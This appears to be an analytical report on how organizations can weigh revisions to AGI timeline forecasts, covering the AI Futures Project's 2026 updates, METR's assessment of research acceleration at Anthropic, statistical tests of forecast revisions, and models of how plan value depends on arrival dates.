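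where *U*_now is the uplift today, *U*_AC the uplift at which AC arrives, and *d* the number of months in which uplift minus one doubles. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and 5. They give 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts AC in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on *U*_now, which nobody can measure well. Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at 4 in an April survey, which gives an AC date of autumn 2027. A METR study found uplift as low as 1.04, which gives spring 2030, though METR thought its method biased the estimate downward. The team also extrapolated from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this agreement as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

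In the same update, the AI Futures Project changed what it was forecasting. Its members had never agreed on whether their dates allowed for a government slowing AI down, and some had explicitly assumed that none would. From August, all the forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as technically feasible. This change may account for part of any difference between an April date and an August date.

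The summary of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said that the November forecast had moved SAR five months earlier. This confused a date with a rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues had written that AI was already speeding up research as much as it did five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario, and the article itself reported this correctly. Kokotajlo's SAR median had moved earlier by about a year or more, from around the end of 2028 to some point in 2027. Lifland had not expected AC, the easier milestone, until January 2030, so Lifland's SAR median must have moved by at least two years.

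The year in the title *AI 2027* was the team's most likely year for the arrival of superintelligence, while the AC median of late 2029 is a median forecast for the automation of coding. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from the gap between them that the team had pushed AGI back by more than two years.

### What caused the November 2026 revision

The largest influence on the November forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from mid-August to late October, with the equivalent of two or three full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power, staff numbers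 and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

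The estimate also varied from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable ways of handling the benchmarks, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR thought the 1.4 figure might be lower than the original estimate because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work.

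Forecasters cared most about how much of the speed-up came from AI itself, because AI that speeds up research can help build better AI, which can speed up research further. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. Outsiders can check this part of the assessment least, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public had to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

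In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra explained why doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress and compute still grows at its old rate, algorithms must now advance three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes 3², or nine, times as much labor. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly estimated that AI now has to speed researchers up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a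 factor of about twelve.

The AI Futures Project estimated from METR's findings that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is about the result of crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. Applying the same 80% to the low end of METR's range, 1.3, gives a multiplier of only 1.24, which would have been much less surprising.

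To turn the 1.7 into dates, the team first kept only those runs of its existing model in which AI was speeding up progress by about that much in November 2026. The median date for SAR in those runs was February 2027. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations of recent trends mostly gave dates between July and December 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. The team published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but thought them very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It could not confidently explain why its model had been so wrong, so the forecast has better evidence for the recent trend than for the causes that would keep it going.

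Others revised their views in the same weeks. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now saw a risk that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher whose estimates the AI Futures Project uses, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) found it odd in an earlier post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that so many people were surprised. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before, and employees of AI companies had long been warning that progress was very fast. Some people objected that forecasters had updated too quickly on evidence they could not see.

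### Forecasts scored against events

Nobody can yet score a forecast for an AI milestone that has not arrived, but many forecasters also predicted nearer events. The *AI 2027* scenario contained dozens of these predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised this to about 75% in July using later data, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%.

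The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure was too generous because it came mainly from benchmark scores and data center construction. The team itself estimated that AI was giving AI researchers only 17% of the predicted help. A member of the team replied that company revenue, a better sign of real-world usefulness, had since risen above the scenario's prediction. If the later METR assessment is right, the speed-up from AI, which had been the weakest measure, went from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it within the year. Part of the earlier shortfall arose because the team had lowered its estimate of how useful AI was at the scenario's start.

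Individual forecasts also went out of date very quickly. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted METR's time horizon for the end of the year, meaning the length of software task that the best AI could complete half the time. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. Cotra's median prediction was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March 5, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Going from 24 hours to 100 takes about two doublings. At the recent pace, that was a little over a year of progress, and Cotra's forecast had moved that far in seven weeks. The February estimate was very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the model having solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours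 at least some of the time.

In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were the furthest behind along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too fast, and not by much. Todd suggests reading their "in six months" as six to eighteen months. These are some of the predictions Todd checked:

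| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
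| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row answered a later AI Impacts survey, and their median was 28 years too late. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Todd had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and had often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued.

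The scores are weaker evidence about AGI dates than they seem, because most of the questions concerned benchmarks and revenue, and AI can do well on tests years before it can replace the people who do the work. Most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. Todd also covers only 18 months, during which progress sped up, so the results may show which groups were more optimistic rather than which were better at forecasting. The results still give an organization reason to doubt that the usual experts exaggerate short-term progress.

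### The size, direction and frequency of revisions

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project published four sets of forecasts. The first moved the date for full coding automation three to five years later, and the other three moved dates earlier, by about a year and a half, about half a year, and at least a year. At that rate, about twelve new forecasts would be published during a three-year grant, and most of them might differ from the previous one by enough to affect a plan.

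Revisions of a year or more matter more as the expected date gets closer. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AC was almost four years away. By August 2026 it was fifteen months away, although only eight months had passed. A two-year project that had seemed likely to finish well before AC would now probably finish after it. A revision of the same size would barely have affected a two-year project when the median was decades away, as in the AI Impacts surveys.

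Most of the recent revisions have been toward earlier dates, but the movement has not been steady. An organization that started slower projects because of the December model would have lost about a year and a half of the extra time by April. Jurkovic's forecast likewise shifted to a date two years later, then returned to the original date.

Forecasters who share a model can also differ from each other by more than any of them has recently changed their own forecast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had much the same evidence, but their median dates for AC were 26 months apart. A board that read Kokotajlo's forecast in April (mid-2028) and Lifland's in August (January 2030) would have thought AC was now expected a year and a half later, even though both forecasters had moved their dates earlier.

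## How to tell a lasting revision from noise

Forecasters sometimes reverse their revisions within months, even large ones, so an organization that changes its plans after each large revision may have to change them back. Nobody can know in advance which revisions will last. But if a forecaster uses evidence well, their revisions will have known statistical properties that other people can check for.

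### Why a good forecaster cannot plan to revise

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will reach some milestone before 2030. She also expects that by next summer, averaging over all the ways the evidence might turn out, she will say 50%. She then already has reason to say 50%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

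*p*ₜ = E[*p*ₜ₊₁ | everything she knows at time *t*]

Carlsmith (2023), in an essay on how people update about AI risk, explains that it can be possible to guess which way a rational forecast will move, though people often assume otherwise. A reader who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The likely change is one point up and the unlikely change is 99 points down, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero.

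AGI dates can drift for a similar reason. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, so the expected wait is ten years. After a year without AGI, the expected wait is still ten years, so the expected date has moved one year later. The forecaster can be 90% sure of making this change. The 10% chance that AGI arrives that year, nine years ahead of the expected date, balances the likely one-year delay. An organization should therefore read little into a date that slips slowly, but time passing without AGI cannot explain a run of moves toward earlier dates.

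Carlsmith also points out that the chance of a probability ever growing to *x* times its present size should be at most 1/*x*. For example, someone who gives AGI before 2028 a 5% chance should think it no more than 10% likely that they will ever raise that to 50%.

Carlsmith worries that people break this rule by waiting to update until they see things they already expect. In one example, a person is 80% sure that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so they should say 42% now. But many people give a much lower number until they see the model. Likewise, a nonprofit that expects to drop its five-year program when the next impressive model appears, and expects that model within months, already has most of its reason to drop the program.

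### When past revisions predict the next one

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this reasoning into a test. If a forecaster has already used all the available information, only news can cause the next revision, so earlier revisions should not help anyone predict it. One way to check is to fit the equation

*R*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *R*ₜ₋₁ + error

where *R*ₜ is the latest revision and *R*ₜ₋₁ the one before. A good forecaster's *b* is zero. A positive *b* means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, so the forecaster reacts too little at first. A negative *b* means that they tend to reverse, because the forecaster overreacts or the published numbers contain random error.

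Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had earlier examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and behaved as if they disliked large, sudden changes.

If AGI forecasters behave the same way, a planner should expect more change than the forecasters have announced. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and a forecaster has just moved a date 12 months earlier. The best guess is that the next revision will take off another 3.6 months and the one after that about one month, with all revisions, including the first, adding up to about 17 months. A board that waits for the next forecast to confirm the first one will probably get its confirmation, but it will have lost the time it spent waiting.

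There are far too few AGI forecasts to estimate *b*. *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of inflation forecasts, used seven events with about 23 monthly forecasts each. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) proposed pooling different events because the test is weak when each has only a few forecasts. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to publish four forecasts a year. At that rate, it would take eleven years to collect the roughly 44 revisions needed to detect a correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence. The team expects AI to take over AI research long before then.

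*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out that the average of many people's forecasts can move because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind. It therefore tracks individuals who have forecast AGI at least twice, but it has only a few forecasts from each.

Metaculus has more data, though it also covers other subjects. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* looked at about 1,000 yes-or-no questions and found that a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. This happened mostly on questions with few predictions, where one careless entry can move the combined forecast. Forecasts on the most popular questions tended slightly to keep moving in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. So a jump on a question that few people follow deserves little weight until it has lasted for some time.

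### Changing one's mind more than one learns

Someone who keeps changing a forecast should, on average, be getting closer to certainty. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, made this idea exact. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. For a single change,

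movement − fall in uncertainty = (2*p*ₜ − 1)(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₊₁)

The forecaster already knows *p*ₜ, and the average of the possible values of *p*ₜ₊₁ equals *p*ₜ, so the right-hand side averages zero. So over any number of revisions, a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance of AGI before 2030 five times, as 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.70.

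| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.0225 | −0.0375 | 0.0600 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.0025 | −0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| Total | 0.1050 | 0.0400 | 0.0650 |

The forecast moved more than two and a half times as much as the fall in uncertainty would justify. All the excess movement came from the two changes back toward 50%, which undid what the forecaster had seemed to learn at the first change.

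This doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake, because the two quantities are equal only on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and states the chance of two heads. If the first toss is a head and the second is a tail, the stated chance goes from 25% to 50% to zero. The movement is 5/16, well above the average of 3/16, even though the person made no error in reasoning.

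For a forecast that starts at 50% and runs until the answer is known, they prove that total movement above 2.69 would justify rejecting, with 95% confidence, the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational. They suspect the true limit is nearer 1.3. The invented forecaster's total movement so far is 0.105. For a test that pools many forecasts, they recommend total movement of at least 3, which would take about 29 series like this one.

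The test also needs probabilities for a fixed event, such as AGI before 2030. A series of expected dates is not enough unless the forecaster also states how uncertain each one is, because someone who is very unsure can reasonably change their expected date a lot. Organizations that want to check their forecasters later should ask for probabilities now.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to questions with more data, using forecasts by 3,408 people of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, so a forecaster's record can show whether they tend to revise too much. Prices on a sports betting market moved only about 5% more than justified.

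Nordhaus's forecasters reacted too little, and these forecasters reacted too much. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This may explain both results. A director who follows AI news every day should therefore be wary of changing their mind after one striking demonstration, and may also give too little weight to an eleven-week investigation inside an AI company.

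### Discounting a noisy revision

Part of a published revision may reflect real news about AI, and the rest may come from modeling choices, mistakes or mood. If the two parts are independent and each averages zero, the best estimate of the real part is

real part = published revision × (variance of the real part ÷ variance of published revisions)

Suppose 60% of the variance in published revisions is signal and a forecaster moves a date 18 months earlier. An organization should then move its own estimate earlier by 18 × 0.6, or about 11 months. If published revisions have a standard deviation of 12 months, the real part of this revision still has a standard deviation of about six months around that 11-month figure.

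An organization could estimate the percentage from the forecaster's past revisions. Suppose each published date contains a new error that doesn't carry over to the next forecast. An error that makes one revision too large will then make the next one too small, so revisions will tend to reverse. Under this assumption, the share of signal is 1 + 2*r*, where *r* is the correlation between successive revisions, and a correlation of −0.2 gives 60%. An organization that had simply copied the forecaster's previous date would have copied its error too, so it should move further than this percentage implies. It can expect the next revision to reverse 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 months, so it should move by about 14 months.

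In practice there is too little data to do this. The AI Futures Project's four sets of forecasts since December 2025 give three pairs of successive revisions. With three pairs, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.6, so the estimated share of signal could easily come out below zero or above 100%.

Another way is to decide which of a forecaster's stated reasons reflect new information. A third of Kokotajlo's April revision came from a changed judgment about what AC requires. If that third is noise, about two-thirds of the revision is signal. But a new model prompted the changed judgment, so counting it as noise is debatable.

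There is also some indirect evidence that people revise AI forecasts for poor reasons. Open Philanthropy (2023), which examined 69 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, cites an analysis that found lower accuracy on AI questions where updates were more numerous and less informative.

The 60% figure is only an illustration, so an organization should try a range of values. If 30% of the 18-month revision is signal, the lasting part is about five months, and if 90% is signal, it is about sixteen. An organization that would make the same decision in both cases does not need a better estimate. Otherwise, it should acknowledge that its decision depends on a number nobody knows.

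Discounting can also go wrong. Todd's halfway predictions, for example, were repeatedly too slow. The formula assumes that errors average zero, but recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in one direction. Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that AI's ability to improve itself would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but even he conceded that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be the next to do so.

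### Checking the November 2026 revision

Statistical tests can provide very little information about a month-old revision, so it is more useful to look at how forecasters arrived at it.

Forecasters can seem further apart than they are when their dates refer to different milestones. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, while Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, an apparent gap of 13 years. They were closer when they estimated the probability of the same event, an intelligence explosion producing AI that is more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gave it about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

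A revision can also correct an earlier oversight. Mowshowitz thought the November updates were in the right direction but months late. A revision that catches up with old evidence reflects little new information about the world, but it may be more likely to last than one based on a single new result, because the old evidence has had more time to be tested.

The distinction matters most when an organization offers the new forecast as an excuse. A company that made a pledge in September cannot easily claim that evidence already available in June has changed its circumstances. Some revisions involve no new evidence. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten quotes Cotra as saying that an earlier change in her estimates came largely from thinking more about the question.

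Agreement among forecasters is also stronger evidence when they have independent information. The people who moved their dates in November were mostly reacting to the same METR assessment. If five forecasters' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, their average is about as reliable as that of 1.2 independent forecasters, since 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) is about 1.2. A board that counts five earlier dates as five separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

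The same caution applies to agreement between the methods that Lifland and colleagues used. Comparing them can reveal mistakes in their assumptions, but the methods rely heavily on data from one company, Anthropic, including its published graph of how far AI has automated its research.

### Whether people updated too quickly

Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then decided within about two weeks that people, including himself, had gone too far. His most important objection concerns experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more of it. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the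 growth of experimental compute would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.

Dividing METR's 1.9 by 1.24 leaves about 1.5 for everything else, compared with the 1.7 that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important, which would make each worth about 1.4. The split matters because a company has to pay for ever-faster growth in computing power, whereas each improvement AI makes to AI research could help produce the next.

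His second objection is that Anthropic's employees probably exaggerated when they reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even if the speed-up were 7 times, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute, which by the same calculation implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times. That figure probably understates the total speed-up from AI, because OpenAI asked what researchers would give up to use its best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, which already helped them. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher than the survey implies.

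These doubts about self-reports weaken the November forecast less than they might seem to. Lifland and colleagues agreed that the reports might be too optimistic, and extrapolating from them gave mid-2028, the latest of their dates. A simpler method assumed only that recent progress would continue at the same pace, and it put SAR before the end of 2027. This method does not depend on self-reports or on AI speeding up research any further. Tadepalli's point about compute could still affect it if Anthropic cannot keep adding experimental compute at the recent rate.

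Tadepalli also counts Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against a runaway lead. He argues that if AI's help with research now decided who was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should not have been able to catch up. DeepMind's published results on automating research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

Finally, he calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric", and mentions people who posted that METR's results made them feel physically ill. Whether a large, one-sided change is a mistake depends on how surprising the evidence was. Suppose a forecaster would raise the chance of SAR in 2027 from 30% to 55% on learning of a speed-up as large as METR's. If she had thought such a finding only 4% likely, the other possible findings would need to lower her estimate by only about one point on average, compared with 25 points if she had thought it 50% likely.

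The large change is therefore reasonable for Kokotajlo, who in August gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. It is harder to defend for people who say they expected METR to find something similar. They can ask themselves whether a much slower result would have moved their dates later by as much.

Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He notes that when progress is exponential, small differences in acceleration can shift dates a lot, so large revisions are likely to continue. An organization can be fairly confident that AI research is moving faster than forecasters assumed in August, but much less confident about the new dates.

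### Forecasts from people who want to drop a pledge

The checks so far assume that the forecaster is trying to be right. But an organization that wants to drop a pledge often employs the forecasters, or at least chooses which forecast to cite. That choice can be biased even if nobody lies. Managers who want to escape a testing requirement may examine forecasts of a late date closely and accept forecasts of an early date after a quick reading.

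Choosing which honest forecast to cite can make a timeline appear to shift. Suppose five forecasters have independent errors with a standard deviation of 12 months. The earliest of their five dates will on average fall about 14 months before the true center of their estimates. A company that always cites the earliest forecast can therefore claim a shift of more than a year when no evidence has changed.

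A company that says only that AGI is "close" can use the claim to justify a decision and never have to admit that it was wrong. Anthropic has made a more specific forecast, predicting powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research found it unclear what probability the company attached to this, though some statements sounded like more than 50%. Because the prediction has a date, it can still be tested, and Redwood Research expected events to prove it clearly false by mid-2027.

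People outside AI companies have motives too. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post that announces their earlier dates, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent. A research director may be tired of a long agenda, and a funder may prefer whatever its peers are funding. Social pressure can also make forecasters too cautious. The Astral Codex Ten reader suggested this had happened with some earlier AI forecasts. A motive is a reason to check the work, but it does not show that the forecast is wrong.

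A company that truly expects AGI within a year should be hurrying to improve its security and its safety research, even where this is expensive. If it has changed only the pledge that was slowing it down, the forecast probably did not cause that change. Another test is whether the company would restore the pledge if the forecast date moved back by the same amount. Its answer is stronger evidence if it is given in writing before the next forecast comes out.

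A forecast that an organization commissioned before anyone proposed breaking the commitment is better evidence than one it commissioned afterwards. A forecast from someone who gains nothing from the decision is also better evidence, which is one reason to arrange outside verification in advance. When neither exists, a board can ask the person who most wants to keep the commitment to choose a second forecaster, and see how far the two forecast dates differ.

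## Whether the plan depends on the arrival date

Even a real and lasting revision may give an organization no reason to change course. A nonprofit that will finish its work well before any plausible date for AGI can ignore the revision, and so can one whose work is equally useful whenever AGI comes. Most plans depend on the date to some degree. To see how much a forecast matters to a plan, an organization has to estimate what the plan is worth for each possible arrival date, multiply each estimate by the probability of that date, and add up the results.

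### A five-year program and a quick project

Suppose a nonprofit can run either a five-year program or a quick project. The program is worth 100 if AGI arrives after it finishes and 10 if AGI arrives sooner. The quick project is worth 50 either way. If *p* is the probability of AGI within five years, the program's expected value is

100 × (1 − *p*) + 10 × *p* = 100 − 90*p*

This equals 50 when *p* is 50/90, or about 0.56, which is the break-even probability. The program is better below that probability, and the quick project is better above it. A revision from 10% to 40% would be large but would not change the decision.

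If a forecaster has published only a median, the nonprofit has to turn it into a probability. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. If the median is *m* years away, the chance of AGI within *n* years is then

1 − 2^(−*n*/*m*)

If the median forecast is 8 years, the chance of AGI within five years is 0.35 and the program is worth 68. If the median is 4 years, the chance is 0.58 and the program is worth 48. Halving the median wait is only just enough to make the quick project the better choice.

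Much also depends on when a program produces its benefit. The table includes a second program that is also worth 100 in total but produces 20 at the end of each year, as a training course might with each class of graduates.

| Median wait for AGI | Chance within five years | Program that pays off at the end | Program that pays off yearly | Quick project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 years | 0.19 | 82 | 88 | 50 |
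| 8 years | 0.35 | 68 | 78 | 50 |
| 4 years | 0.58 | 48 | 61 | 50 |
| 2 years | 0.82 | 26 | 40 | 50 |

The yearly program remains the better choice until the median falls below about two years and nine months. People who ask only whether a project will finish before the median date miss this, because they treat a project that finishes a month after that date as worthless.

Near the break-even point, a wrong choice does little harm. With a median of four years, the nonprofit loses two points by choosing the program whose benefits come at the end. With a median of two years it loses 24, but in that case even a rough forecast is enough to show which choice is better.

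The estimates of what each plan is worth deserve as much attention as the forecast. The quick project overtakes the program when the median falls to 4.3 years. That threshold would be 5.9 years if the quick project were worth 60, and 3.2 years if it were worth 40. Few boards could confidently say which of these values is right.

An organization deciding whether to break a commitment has usually started the program already, so only the remaining time matters. With these payoffs, it should switch if the median wait is shorter than about 85% of the time left. In February 2026, for example, Jurkovic's median was the end of 2029, and by mid-November it was around the end of 2027. Someone who began a two-year project in February would have had 15 months left in November, with the median about 13 and a half months away. The threshold for switching was just under 13 months, so finishing would still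 have been slightly better, even though the forecast had moved two years. Any cost of breaking the commitment would strengthen the case for finishing.

Real forecasts seldom have a constant yearly chance. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, twelve years after his essay. A constant chance with that median would give 25% within five years and 90% within 40. Ord's forecast gives about 20% within five years and doesn't reach 90% for a century. An organization should therefore ask its forecaster for the probability it needs, and calculate that probability from the median only if it has to.

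The organization also has to choose the right event. A reader of Ord's essay objected that milestones such as AI being able to take over from humanity are so vague that people may argue for years about whether AI has reached them. An organization can avoid some of this dispute by asking what would make its own plan stop working. For a course that trains AI researchers, that might be when companies stop hiring its graduates, which the director can observe.

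Plans unrelated to AI can also depend on the arrival date. *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* gives at least a 50% chance of transformative AI within one to six years, and argues that funders in other fields are not acting as if they believed it.

### Switching to work that pays off within a year

Jurkovic drew one of the most drastic conclusions from the November forecasts. Jurkovic thinks the median date for superintelligence may now be early 2028 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. If the leading company fails to align its systems while AI research accelerates, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. Most nontechnical work in AI safety would pay off later than that, so Jurkovic advises the people who do it to press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby the state of California.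 If a severe incident occurs in the next six months, they should also lobby the federal government. Technical people outside the companies should mostly measure AI progress and gather evidence of risk, though Jurkovic wants some to keep working on alignment.

With this forecast's median wait of 15 months and a constant chance of arrival each month, AGI has a 94% chance of arriving before the five-year program ends, so the program is worth only 16. The quick project could lose two-thirds of its value and still be worth slightly more.

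But quick projects may be worth much less than they seem. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, looked into working on California legislation after reading Jurkovic's estimate that only 15 full-time people were doing so. California bills usually take effect the following January, so a measure that has to work within six to twelve months needs an urgency clause (which requires a two-thirds vote), a place in the budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Moses concludes that passing new bills in time would be much harder but not impossible. A historian or course organizer with no lobbying experience might add little.

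Jurkovic's advice also works best if some people don't follow it. A pause is useful mainly because of what people do with the extra time, so if lobbyists win one, slow research and training become valuable again. If everyone in the field had moved to lobbying, nobody would be ready to use the pause. This is a good reason for some groups to continue with slow work, but it does not show that the right number of groups are doing it now.

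### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord argues that because well-informed forecasters disagree so much, everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates and plan for the whole range. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from this range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

Ord applies the same reasoning to his own work. After writing *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, he thought there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have much effect. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about 1 in 5, so a new book would keep 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It would still be his best option unless another project was worth more than 80% as much. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years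 to pay off, allowing for AI timelines will leave it the best about half the time.

Ord also thinks that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AGI. But he worries that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against it. If AGI comes in 2035, different companies may be leading the field, and the United States will have had at least one more president. Work designed around today's companies and officials may then be of little use.

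The best reply to Ord is that his conclusion depends on his forecast. With a constant chance of arrival each year, the book would keep 42% of its value if the median arrival date were four years away, but only about 6% if it were 15 months away. Ord published the essay before the METR assessment, and he could answer that an investigation of one company should not settle a long dispute among experts. Even so, anyone who uses his method now has to use their own probability instead of his.

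Ord's examples are also weaker evidence than they seem. He co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and 17 years later it had more than 10,000 members. He also had time to write *The Precipice*, though he had doubted he would. These cases show how much slow work can achieve when there turns out to be enough time, but they don't show whether there is enough time now.

### Early AGI and leverage

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the argument that an organization should plan for early AGI even if it is unlikely. People who make this argument say the organization's work would matter most then, because fewer people would be prepared and the risk of AI taking over would be higher. The paper separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, meaning the good that an organization's work would do if the scenario happened. It compares three scenarios,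 in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

For work that aims to prevent an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if AI does not take over. Two contributors estimated this value by multiplying together the chances of avoiding several other disasters, including extreme concentration of power. One contributor's estimate was 29% higher for the 2035 scenario than for the 2027 one, and the other's was 54% higher. A group would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good as a one-point reduction in the 2035 scenario.

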